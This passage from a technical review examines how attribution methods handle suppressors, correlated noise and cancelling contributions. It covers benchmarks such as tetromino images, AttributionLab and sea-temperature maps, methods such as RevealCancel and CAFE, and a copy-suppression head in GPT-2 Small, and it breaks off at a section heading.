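- Rigid: a T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- XOR: both shapes in fixed places, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

The background is white noise (independent in every pixel), correlated noise (heavily blurred white noise) or a natural photograph. With correlated noise, a model can use the pixels around a shape to estimate the background underneath it and subtract that background, which makes the surrounding pixels suppressors.

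The study compared sixteen attribution methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. One metric, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the scores would have to move across the image to lie evenly on the important pixels. Another is the share of the total absolute score that falls on those pixels. A map with equal scores everywhere would already get about 12.5 per cent in the XOR task, where two shapes cover an eighth of the image, but only about 1.6 per cent in the rigid task, which uses one smaller shape. (Both figures ignore a slight blurring of the shapes' edges.)

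Correlated noise led to worse explanations than white noise in most cases. The drop, measured by the share of the score that fell on the shape, was largest in the rigid task. Clark and colleagues plot the results for each method without giving averages, and describe the methods as performing fairly similarly within most combinations of task and model. The evidence therefore supports a general decline but does not show which method is affected most.

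The size of the decline is hard to interpret because the signal strength changed along with the noise. Clark and colleagues chose a strength for each background at which the models reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. For the fully connected network, the settings and results were:

| Task | Signal strength, white noise | Signal strength, correlated noise | Accuracy, white noise | Accuracy, correlated noise |
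|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 87.9% | 100.0% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 0.04 | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| Rigid | 0.575 | 0.375 | 88.9% | 99.5% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 100.0% |

In the linear task, the network did better with correlated (blurred) noise than with white noise, although the signal was a third weaker. This is good evidence that it cancels the background, since blurred noise, unlike white noise, is easy to predict from neighbouring pixels. But the weaker signal may also make explanations worse on its own, and only the XOR task keeps the signal strength the same for both kinds of noise.

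Gjølbye and colleagues later ran a cleaner test on a small version of the XOR images. They fixed the signal strength at 0.2 and replaced the white noise with correlated noise in steps. Every method except PatternLocal, the one they were proposing, got worse as the share of correlated noise grew.

A more basic problem with the benchmark is that a high score is weak evidence that a method explains the network. Sharp shapes on a smooth background are easy to find without examining the network. A Laplace filter, which detects edges and uses no information about the model, beat nearly all the attribution methods in the rigid and XOR tasks with correlated noise. Clark and colleagues themselves advise caution about the rigid task, where the shapes stand out far more than objects usually do in real images.

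PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear task and best in the XOR task, but worse when the shapes moved around. They tended to highlight both shapes whatever the image contained, which happens to be correct in the XOR task because every image there contains both.

The XOR task also shows a limit of the statistical definition of importance. Each shape is lighter or darker equally often in both classes, so no single pixel carries any information about the class, as with the two coins in the previous section. Clark and colleagues describe their important pixels as equivalent to the pixels with a statistical relation to the class, but the two sets differ in this task, where pixels count as important only because of how the researchers built the images.

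### PatternLocal, a local version of the activation pattern

An activation pattern describes a linear model over a whole dataset. PatternLocal applies the same idea to a single decision of a non-linear model:

1. Describe each input with fewer numbers if necessary, for instance one for each superpixel (a patch of neighbouring pixels).
2. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model with weights w to the network's behaviour around the input in question.
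3. Compute this linear model's output, ỹ = wᵀx, for real training examples, giving more weight to those close to the input.
4. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with that output:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the estimate stable when there are few nearby examples. Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ instead of the true label because an explanation computed from the true label would describe the task rather than the model.

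One worked example has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) removes the distractor d and recovers s₁s₂. For s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, its gradient is (0.5, 2, 1.5), so the suppressor x₃ scores three times as much as x₁. The covariance between x₃ and the gradient-weighted sum ỹ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.5x₃ is the variance of d times (0.5 − 2 + 1.5), which is zero. PatternLocal therefore gives scores proportional to (0.5, 2, 0).

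The derivation assumes that the covariances near the input are the same as in the whole dataset, which is true only if the neighbourhood covers most of the data. Suppose that s₁, s₂ and d are normally distributed with variance 1, and that the weighting in step 3 follows a bell curve of width b. With b = 3 the suppressor's score is 7 per cent of the largest score, and with b = 1 it is 29 per cent. As b approaches zero, the score rises to 75 per cent, the same as for the plain gradient, because the weighting removes the correlation that reveals the suppressor. A wide neighbourhood avoids this, but the linear model from step 2 may then describe the network poorly.

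On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR and rigid tasks, except for rigid shapes on correlated noise, where the edge filters did as well or better.

Gjølbye and colleagues also used 7,500 brain scan slices with artificial lesions, from a benchmark in which a network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones. They first compared complete maps, and then only the parts with a score above 0.9 on a scale where the maximum is 1:

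| Method | Distance from lesions, all scores | Score outside lesions, all scores | Distance, top scores | Score outside lesions, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93.3% | 0.171 | 80.4% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 95.6% | 0.185 | 100.0% |

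When all scores are included, PatternLocal hardly improves on LIME and does worse than Integrated Gradients, the gradient and the edge filter. When only the top scores are kept, its share outside the lesions is 82.7 per cent, compared with 97.6 per cent for LIME, and its distance is the shortest of any method. Integrated Gradients has a much lower average share outside the lesions, but the standard deviation is 43 percentage points because its few remaining pixels are often either mostly right or mostly wrong. Part of PatternLocal's error comes from the superpixels, which do not follow the outlines of the lesions. The claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods does not hold on these scans.

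Tuning may also have helped PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues tried 200 configurations for each combination of task and signal strength, which took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores. Training a classifier took about 15 minutes on one core. PatternLocal had four adjustable settings, LIME had one, and several competitors had none. The search minimised the distance from the correct map, which nobody has for a real model. An auditor would have to choose the width of the neighbourhood some other way, and according to the calculation above, the suppressor's score depends heavily on that width.

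The method also needs representative training data close to each input it explains, and it needs each feature to mean the same thing in every example. Brain scans in a standard position meet the second condition fairly well, but ordinary photographs often do not.

### A network built by hand

All of these benchmarks train a network and assume that it learns to use the features the benchmark's designers intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that equally accurate models can rely on different features. They trained a network on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, it always classified the edge objects correctly but did no better than chance on the central ones. A benchmark that counted both objects as important would have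 given a lower score to an attribution method that correctly ignored the central ones.

Two training images are an extreme case, and the benchmarks with suppressors already allow for this problem to some extent. Their metrics mostly don't penalise a method for leaving out important pixels, but do penalise it for scoring unimportant ones. The objection matters more for how to interpret those penalties. If a network really subtracts the background, a score on a background pixel correctly shows that the network uses that pixel, even though the benchmark counts it as a false positive because the pixel is unimportant in the data.

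Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their main network looks at an image with patches of four colours and reports which colour covers the most pixels. It recognises colours with units that check for one exact number. A unit that tests whether x is greater than i computes

ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

which is 1 for whole numbers above i and 0 otherwise. To check for the number 5, the network tests for numbers greater than 4 and greater than 5 and subtracts the second result from the first. For x = 200, the first test computes 196 − 195, which has a cancellation ratio of 391. The second computes 195 − 194, and the final difference is 0.

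The right answer follows from the design. Pixels of the winning colour count as 1, pixels of the other three colours as −1 because they lower the winner's probability, and background pixels as 0. A method passes if its F1 score, which combines the share of its scores on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels it finds, is at least 0.5. The main results were:

- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed only when the test ignored signs.
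- Integrated Gradients and occlusion (covering parts of the image) passed with the true background colour as the baseline. They failed with black, although the background is nearly black.
- LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into superpixels.

Black is a problem because it is outside the known set of colours, and Zhang and colleagues added units that respond unpredictably to such colours, to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. These units also disturb the common tests that remove pixels and measure the change in output. The published correlations between these tests' rankings of eight methods and the correct ranking were 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65 with the extra units and 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 without them. Correlations calculated from the rankings printed alongside are different, at −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the units and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43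 without. In both sets of values, the tests do worse when the network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs, although eight methods is a small sample and the correct ranking took signs into account only with the extra units.

These results are only partly relevant to cancellation. The images contain no shared noise and no suppressors, so the benchmark does not test how a method treats an input that only removes noise. The large cancelling terms are inside the colour detectors, but the test scores pixels, not hidden units. The DeepSHAP result is still relevant, because a method that gets signs wrong cannot reveal cancellation even if it finds every relevant pixel.

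### Correlated inputs without a distractor

Correlation can cause trouble even when every input matters. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, used artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 grid cells. They built on the benchmark in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), where the target is a sum of separate functions, one for each cell:

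F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₆₀(x₄₆₀)

The right score for a cell is simply the value of its own function.

To strengthen the correlations, they mixed the real correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, which is equivalent to adding the same random rise or fall to every cell. The target is calculated from the final temperatures, so this shared part contributes to the target and, though it resembles a distractor, does not need to be removed. They used nine levels of correlation and between a thousand and a million training examples. For each combination, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks.

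Average agreement with the right scores did not fall as correlation increased, although Krell and colleagues had expected it to. With a thousand examples it rose at first, perhaps because smoother maps are easier to learn from. But the results became much more variable, with some maps close to the right answer and others far from it. This spread was much smaller with a million examples. SHAP and gradient times input behaved similarly.

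Accurate networks can differ in how they use their inputs. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, and the two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.999. A model that computes 3x₁ − x₂ explains 99.8 per cent of the variance in the target. When both inputs are 1, its contributions are 3 and −1 instead of 1 and 1, and its cancellation ratio is 2 instead of 1. Its error is small because its output differs from the target only when x₁ and x₂ differ. High correlation can therefore allow unnecessary cancellation, though for linear models at least, any penalty on large weights would discourage it.

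Treating the two inputs as one removes the disagreement, because the pair contributes 2 in both models. This may help explain why, in the same study, scores for superpixels varied much less between networks than scores for single cells.

Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions, and that the attribution methods described them about as faithfully as before. They base this on two faithfulness measures that hardly changed as correlation increased. Both measures replace only some of the cells, which creates maps unlike any in the training data when the cells are strongly correlated. Zhang and colleagues found tests of this kind unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, so the conclusion is plausible but not secure.

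The study also found that when networks' maps agreed with each other, they tended to agree with the right answer. When the right answer is unknown, researchers can therefore train the same network several times and distrust the scores if they differ widely. This check would not detect a suppressor that every good model needs, because it would get a similar score in all the networks.

### How the definition decides the ranking

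Across the benchmarks, correlated inputs make attribution scores harder to trust. The scores get worse on average in the tetromino images, but mainly become more variable in the temperature maps. The results also depend on whether the input is divided into pixels, superpixels or groups of grid cells. LIME is unreliable in several of the benchmarks. Krell and colleagues found practically no agreement between its scores and the right ones and dropped it, while Zhang and colleagues got good results from it by dividing the image better.

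The benchmarks give conflicting results for methods that measure contributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation did only moderately well on the 8 × 8 images but was nearly perfect on another hand-built network, which counts white pixels, divides the count by a fixed number and outputs the remainder. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP were also nearly perfect on that network. The plain gradient was among the better methods on the 8 × 8 images, but it had almost no correlation with the right scores for the temperature maps.

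Much of this follows from how each benchmark defines the right answer. *Carefully Choose the Baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) notes that attributing a prediction to its inputs has no single solution. The choice of definition can greatly change how inputs are ranked. In the two-sensor model with readings of 101 and 100, only sensor 1 is important under the statistical definition, but both sensors are important under the definition used for hand-built networks, because changing either reading alone changes the output.

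| Method | Scores | AUROC, only sensor 1 important | Share of score on sensor 1 | F1 score, both sensors important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 101 and −100 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| PatternAttribution | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The F1 column is computed from the absolute values of the scores, after scaling the positive and negative scores separately so that the largest of each has size 1, as Zhang and colleagues do. PatternAttribution ranks first or joint first under the statistical definition and last under the other.

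The result also depends on the metric. Integrated Gradients gets a perfect AUROC because 101 is slightly larger than 100, although half of its total score is on the suppressor. If the signal were −1 instead of 1, the scores would be 99 and −100, and the AUROC would drop from 1 to 0 with the same model and method. When contributions nearly cancel, a metric that uses only their order can depend on the small remainder, so the share of the total score is a safer measure.

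Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two definitions by keeping only inputs that are statistically related to the target and get a high score from a conventional method. In the two-sensor model, this would leave only sensor 1, which suits a scientist looking for the signal but not an engineer who maintains the sensors.

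## Opposing inputs inside single neurons

Opposing inputs can reduce a neuron's output to zero, as in the toy heart-attack detector ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). When chest pain (x₁) and pain that worsens with breathing (x₂) are both present, gradient-based methods give each symptom a score of zero. Two attribution methods recover some of the lost information by treating positive and negative contributions separately.

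### The RevealCancel rule

DeepLIFT's basic rule for a ReLU, called Rescale, multiplies every contribution to a neuron by the same factor. This factor is the change in the neuron's output from its baseline, divided by the change in its summed input. For the heart-attack neuron, the factor is 0/(−0.1), so both scores are zero.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive contributions as one group and the negative contributions as another. Let p and n be the totals of the two groups (n is negative), z₀ the neuron's sum at the baseline and f the activation function. Then

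positive part = ½[f(z₀ + p) − f(z₀)] + ½[f(z₀ + p + n) − f(z₀ + n)]

negative part = ½[f(z₀ + n) − f(z₀)] + ½[f(z₀ + p + n) − f(z₀ + p)]

Each part is the average of what a group adds when it comes first and when it comes second, so the parts are the Shapley values of a two-player game. For the heart-attack neuron, z₀ = 0, p = 0.9 and n = −1. The positive part is ½(0.9) + ½(0) = 0.45 and the negative part is ½(0) + ½(−0.9) = −0.45.

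RevealCancel gives the same result as Baseline Shapley when each group has one input, but the two can differ when there are more. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes RevealCancel as splitting the interaction between the groups equally, then dividing each group's part among its members by the Rescale rule. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₃) with all inputs at 1, RevealCancel gives x₃ a score of −0.75. Baseline Shapley gives −0.83 because it also considers the orders in which x₃ is added between x₁ and x₂. RevealCancel is less accurate, but it needs only four values of f per neuron, however many inputs there are.

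RevealCancel is most useful when an output requires several inputs together. Shrikumar and colleagues simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters, inserted binding sites for two proteins, and trained a network on tasks that included detecting sequences with both kinds of site. Unlike RevealCancel, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a clear site for one of the proteins a total score of zero or less, even though detecting both kinds depends on that site.

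A neuron can also be silent because its input is only noise, in which case the user wants scores of zero. RevealCancel may carry this noise into the scores. In the DNA experiment, the cleanest scores came from using RevealCancel only in the final, fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers, whose neurons probably detect short patterns. The user therefore has to judge which silent neurons matter, because the formula does not identify them.

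### What counts as a conflict

Dejl and colleagues, in the May 2025 version of their paper, define conflicts for any neuron, group of layers or whole model. Write F for the output and "without" for resetting inputs to their baseline values. A group of inputs C counteracts another group C′ if

[F(x) − F(x without C)] / [F(x without C) − F(x without C and C′)] < 0

The numerator is the effect of C when C′ is present, and the denominator is the effect of C′ when C is absent. For the heart-attack neuron, x₂ counteracts x₁ because (0 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0) = −1. But x₁ does not counteract x₂, because removing chest pain leaves the output at 0. Two groups are in conflict if either counteracts the other.

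The magnitude of a counteraction is the smaller of the numerator and denominator, ignoring signs. The magnitude of a conflict is the larger of the values from the two directions, which is 0.9 here. Attribution scores hide a conflict if the counteracted group's scores add up to zero or do not have the opposite sign to the counteracting group's scores. They underreport the conflict if their total is smaller than its magnitude. The zeros from gradient-based methods therefore hide the conflict, and the 0.45 from RevealCancel underreports it.

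The standard amounts to a decision that an input deserves credit for everything it would have done unopposed, which completeness does not require.

Conflict also differs from noise removal. In a linear model, two inputs conflict exactly when their contributions have opposite signs. The two sensors with readings of 101 and 100 have a conflict of magnitude 100. But the brain-recording classifier with weights (1, 2) uses its second channel to remove noise even when both contributions are positive and so don't conflict. The heart-attack neuron has a conflict but no shared noise.

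### How CAFE computes its scores

Dejl and colleagues propose Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE), a method that carries two non-negative totals through the network for every neuron: s⁺ for influences that raise its value and s⁻ for influences that lower it.

1. At the input, each difference from the baseline goes into s⁺ if it is positive and into s⁻ if it is negative.
2. At a weighted sum, a positive weight keeps an amount in its total and a negative weight moves it to the other one. Constant terms (biases) join the total that matches their sign.
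3. At an activation function, CAFE makes two estimates of how much of each total gets through. The linear flow scales the total by the change that actually happened, much as Rescale does. The peak flow adds what the total would have done without its opponent.
4. A backward pass distributes the final totals among the inputs and biases, using the proportions from step 3 as fixed multipliers.

A constant c between 0 and 1, the conflict sensitivity, mixes the two flows:

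multiplier = [(1 − c) × linear flow + c × peak flow] / incoming total

In the heart-attack neuron, s⁺ is 0.9 and s⁻ is 1. Both linear flows are 0 because the output did not change. The peak flow for s⁺ is ReLU(0.9) − ReLU(0) = 0.9, and CAFE assigns the same amount to s⁻ so that the two balance. With c = 1, the multipliers are 0.9/0.9 = 1 and 0.9/1 = 0.9, and the scores are 0.9 and −0.9. With c = 0.5, the scores are 0.45 and −0.45, the same as RevealCancel gives, and with c = 0 they are zero.

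The methods differ more clearly around a threshold. For ReLU(x₁ − kx₂) with both inputs at 1, the formulas give:

| k | RevealCancel | CAFE, c = 0 | CAFE, c = 0.5 | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | (0.505, −0.495) | (1, −0.99) | (1, −0.99) | (1, −0.99) |
| 1.01 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) |

RevealCancel and CAFE with c = 1 avoid the jump that Integrated Gradients makes here, while CAFE with c = 0.5 keeps half of it. For an active ReLU neuron, c makes no difference, and CAFE reports the full contributions. If the two sensors fed an active ReLU, CAFE would give 101 and −100, and RevealCancel would give 51 and −50.

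Giving each input two scores can reveal conflicts that any single score would hide. A network can test whether two binary inputs are equal by computing 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When both inputs are 1, both neurons output 0, and each input raises one neuron's pre-activation and lowers the other's. RevealCancel gives both inputs a score of zero because these effects cancel. CAFE with c = 1 gives each input a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1, and attributes the network's output of 1 to the bias.

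CAFE also limits the linear flow to the size of the peak flow. This matters for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative sums. In one example, the sum is 50x₁ − 51x₂, the baseline is (1, 1) and the input is (2, 2). The output moves from −0.16 to −0.05, but Integrated Gradients gives scores of −5.66 and 5.77. With c = 0, CAFE limits the scores to −0.05 and 0.16.

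Dejl and colleagues prove that with c = 1 and a baseline of zeros, CAFE never hides or underreports a minimal conflict (one that no smaller groups would produce) inside a single neuron of a ReLU multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. They also prove that for every c, the positive scores minus the negative scores satisfy linearity, and also completeness if the biases are included.

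None of this guarantees correct scores for a whole network. Dejl and colleagues give the counterexample ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)), which is zero for every x. At x = 1, CAFE with c = 1 gives x a score of 1 and the bias a score of −1. This breaks the dummy axiom, because x never affects the output and should score zero. CAFE also breaks implementation invariance, a violation they accept because they want to report conflicts that never change the output.

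### Tests on synthetic and real data

For a test with known answers, Dejl and colleagues generated pairs of inputs in which a binary switch cancels a continuous feature. The target is the weighted sum of the features whose switches are off. When a switch is on, the benchmark gives the feature its full contribution and the switch the same amount with the opposite sign. With two features and ReLU networks, the typical errors (root mean square) were:

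| Method | Trained networks | Hand-built networks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.18 | 3.31 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

CAFE with c = 1 had the lowest error in all fourteen set-ups, but the benchmark defines the right answer by the same full-credit standard that CAFE follows. Under that standard, a method that gives half credit to both sides has half the error of one that gives none, as the table shows for c = 0.5 and roughly for Shapley values. The test is therefore good evidence that CAFE computes what it is meant to in trained networks, but weak evidence that full credit is better than half. It did not include RevealCancel, the closest competitor, because its only available software was out of date.

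A fairer comparison used seven tabular datasets on subjects such as reoffending, credit, income and deaths in intensive care. It measured infidelity, which is the error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes as noise disturbs the inputs. On MLPs, CAFE with c = 0.5 matched or beat every method of similar speed. Its error was about 14 per cent lower on one credit dataset (11.89 against 13.81 for Integrated Gradients), under 1 per cent lower on the reoffending data and no lower on another credit dataset. Shapley sampling, which is much slower, did better than CAFE on a dataset of forest types.

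CAFE also did best among the fast methods on five of the seven datasets with FT-Transformers, which are transformers adapted to tabular data. Its treatment of conflicts can't explain most of this result, because c = 0 did better than c = 0.5 on four datasets and equally well on a fifth at the smaller of two noise levels. On the MLPs, c = 0.5 did better than c = 0 on six datasets and equally well on the seventh. Half credit may work well there because noise switches a silenced neuron on only some of the time.

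In a small circuit from one of the intensive-care networks, one neuron raises the predicted risk of death when blood oxygen is low, but old age and a planned admission counteract the effect of low oxygen. For an 89-year-old with slightly low oxygen and a planned admission, the neuron was inactive. Oxygen received a score of 0 from Integrated Gradients, 0.21 from RevealCancel and 0.42 from CAFE (c = 1). CAFE also gave age a positive score of 0.54 and a negative score of 0.27, because age lowers the activity of a second neuron that reduces the predicted risk. A doctor who saw only the zero could conclude that the model ignores oxygen, when it might respond to the same reading in a younger emergency patient.

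Dejl and colleagues also use the two sets of scores to compute a conflict score, which is the smaller of the total positive and total negative scores over all inputs. For the two sensors, it is 100. When there are no biases, the cancellation ratio of the scores is 1 + 2 × (conflict score) / |net output|, which here is 1 + 200/1 = 201.

They tested whether the conflict score can detect new data that differ from the training data. In the first test's training set, two features always agreed, and either could predict the label. On new data, the score rose when the features disagreed and fell when one was missing. In a second test, image classifiers learned from pairs of digits in which both digits indicated the label. Replacing the bottom digit with a random digit or a picture of clothing reduced the classifiers' largest output by similar amounts, but the conflict score tended to rise more for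 the random digits. The score might therefore help distinguish contradictory evidence from missing evidence.

Dejl and colleagues call this work largely exploratory. A high conflict score doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. For example, doubling the distractor in the two-sensor model from 100 to 200 also doubles the score, but the output remains exactly right.

### How common are conflicts?

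Dejl and colleagues report that on average 49 per cent of neurons in their MLPs and 30 per cent in their FT-Transformers are in conflict. The MLP figures range from 31 per cent for the intensive-care data to 80 per cent for a credit dataset, and the transformer figures from 24 to 37 per cent. According to the appendix, these are the shares of inactive neurons with non-zero inputs, so they can include neurons whose inputs do not oppose each other.

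It therefore overcounts. A neuron that computes ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) is inactive at (1, 1) and has non-zero inputs, but both inputs lower its pre-activation, so there is no conflict. One of the paper's propositions implies that, with a baseline of zeros, an inactive ReLU neuron is in conflict only if at least one contribution is positive.

In wide layers this error is probably small. If each contribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, only one in 512 inactive neurons with ten non-zero inputs has no positive contribution. A bigger problem is that the definition sets no minimum size for a conflict. ReLU(0.001x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) counts as much as the heart-attack neuron, although its conflict has a magnitude of only 0.001. Biases count as inputs, so a detector also counts as much when it stays inactive because its input is too weak to overcome its negative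 bias. Shrikumar and colleagues would rather have scores of zero in such cases.

However, the figure is too low as an estimate of all conflicts. An active ReLU neuron is also in conflict when it has both positive and negative contributions, as nearly every neuron with many inputs does. The count excludes these active neurons because gradient-based methods do report their contributions.

The 49 per cent therefore mainly measures how many neurons are switched off. In a network without biases, whose weights are random and symmetric around zero, about half the neurons would be off, and nearly all of those would be in conflict. The figure is evidence that hidden conflicts are possible in many places, but not that training creates them or that they affect many decisions. The transformer figure is even harder to interpret, because those networks use GELU, whose output is rarely exactly zero, and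 the appendix gives no threshold for calling such a neuron inactive. A more informative count would weight each silenced contribution by its size and its effect on the final output.

### Why dropping the negative contributions does not help

A tempting alternative is to ignore negative contributions altogether. The z⁺ rule, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, divides each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

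share of input i = max(cᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(cⱼ, 0)

All shares lie between 0 and 1, so the share of 10,100 per cent from the two-sensor model cannot occur. For readings of 101 and 100, the whole score goes to sensor 1, the one that contains the signal, but only because the distractor happens to be positive. If the distractor is −100, the readings are −99 and −100, the contributions are −99 and 100, and the whole score goes to sensor 2.

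In deep networks, explanations of different outputs can also become almost identical. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced this problem to the mathematics of non-negative numbers. In a network with two neurons per layer, for example, each neuron might pass 0.6 of its score to the neuron directly below and 0.4 to the other. After five layers, the input scores are (0.5002, 0.4998) for output 1 and (0.4998, 0.5002) for output 2. If the shares are instead 3 and −2, which also add up to 1, the scores are (1,563, −1,562) and (−1,562, 1,563). These scores are much larger and nearly cancel, but they distinguish the outputs. Taking their absolute values would make the two explanations nearly identical again.

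Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as more matrices are multiplied, under conditions that exclude cases such as orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector. The later layers, which determine the predicted class, can then change only the scale or sign of the explanation. Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convolutions slow the convergence, so its extent in practice must be measured.

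They used 200 photographs and two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With the z⁺ rule, explanations of the correct class and of a random class were almost identical. On one picture, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" hardly differed. Replacing the weights of the later layers with random numbers also left the maps largely unchanged. They suggest that few people had noticed this, partly because most test images contain a single object, so a map that highlights it looks reasonable for any class.

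A common variant keeps a small negative part by doubling the positive shares and subtracting the negative ones once, but its maps still converged. Weighting the positive shares by 5 and the negative ones by 4 reduced the problem on VGG-16 but made the maps noisy. PatternAttribution also failed, although it did well on several benchmarks with suppressors. The proof does not cover PatternAttribution, so the explanation of its failure rests on measurements from a single set of patterns.

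DeepLIFT was the only method with modified propagation rules that passed. It keeps positive and negative scores separate, but a negative weight converts one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this conversion, DeepLIFT failed too.

CAFE has the same kind of exchange, so its net scores should avoid the problem. The sum of the magnitudes of an input's positive and negative scores may still have the problem, because it depends on the absolute values of the weights, which again form a chain of non-negative matrices. In a deep network, that sum could carry little information about which class the model chose.

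### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) looked for opposing contributions inside InceptionV1, a trained image classifier. They multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of a unit's sum before the ReLU, then added up the positive and negative products separately. Taking the gradient before the ReLU avoids the zero gradient that an inactive neuron has after it. For the heart-attack neuron, this method would give a positive total of 0.9 and a negative total of −1.

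One of the units responds to curves in a particular orientation. Some image patches, such as areas of uniform colour, produced almost no positive or negative contribution, while others produced large amounts of both. Sometimes the opposing contributions came from different places, with a curve in the preferred orientation in one and an inhibiting curve in another, and sometimes they came from the same place. A sum near zero can therefore mean either that the patch contained nothing relevant to the unit or that strong evidence cancelled, and the unit's output alone doesn't show which.

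Large opposing contributions do not prove that a network is weighing evidence, because they can also come from cancelling interference between features. Networks can represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition, and features that share units interfere with each other. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six independent inputs. With twelve hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, an input also made positive and negative contributions to the other outputs, and these largely cancelled. The input was irrelevant to those outputs, and the negative weights were removing its interference, much as an array does.

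Other cancellation is needed for the task. A network that checks whether exactly one of two inputs is on can excite its output when either is on and inhibit it when both are. Hamblin and colleagues could distinguish this from interference in their small networks because they knew how to compute the right answer. In InceptionV1 they had only indirect evidence. They compared 20 random units in each layer and found that the images that activated each unit most were nearly all different from one unit to the next. In deep layers, however, the images with the largest opposing contributions were often the same for many units. Superposition would produce this overlap, but so would images that strongly activate the whole earlier layer, because stronger activations enlarge the contributions to every unit.

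## Opposing components inside language models

Whole components of a language model can oppose each other, just as inputs can inside one neuron. The running total to which a transformer's components add is a vector, often called the residual stream. The model keeps one such running vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Every layer adds the output of its attention heads and then the output of its MLP:

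xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + attentionₗ + MLPₗ

No component can overwrite the vector, so a later one can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary to get that token's logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. Direct logit attribution computes these terms to estimate each component's direct effect, treating the final rescaling as fixed.

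A transformer has far more neurons and attention outputs than its running vector has dimensions. In 2021, Elhage and co-authors speculated that some components free up space in this vector by clearing what earlier ones wrote, as *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* recounts. If so, the earlier and later components would contribute terms of opposite sign.

### A head that lowers the logit of a repeated word

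The best-understood opposing component is an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that this head, number 7 in layer 10, mainly stops the model from repeating words. The prompt "All's fair in love and" shows how:

1. Earlier components predict "love", because that word has already appeared.
2. The head attends to the earlier "love", because its attention favours tokens that the model is currently predicting.
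3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Two checks on the weights support this account. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends only to that token, the token is among the ten whose logits fall most. When the running vector predicts a single token, the head attends most strongly to that same token in 95.7 per cent of cases.

McDougall and colleagues also ran an ablation on ordinary web pages, which are messier than these idealised inputs. They removed everything from the head's output except its lowering of the model's predictions for the tokens it attended to, and they kept this only for the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly. The head retained 76.9 per cent of its original direct effect on the output probabilities.

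Earlier studies of narrow tasks found similar heads that favoured the wrong answer. In those tasks the right answer is a name that has already appeared, so suppressing repeats makes the model's predictions worse. Direct logit attribution correctly gives the head a large negative score on those prompts. But over ordinary text it improves the model's predictions, so the negative score does not mean the head is defective. A search that keeps only components with positive scores leaves the head out of the explanation.

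### A head whose output later heads erase

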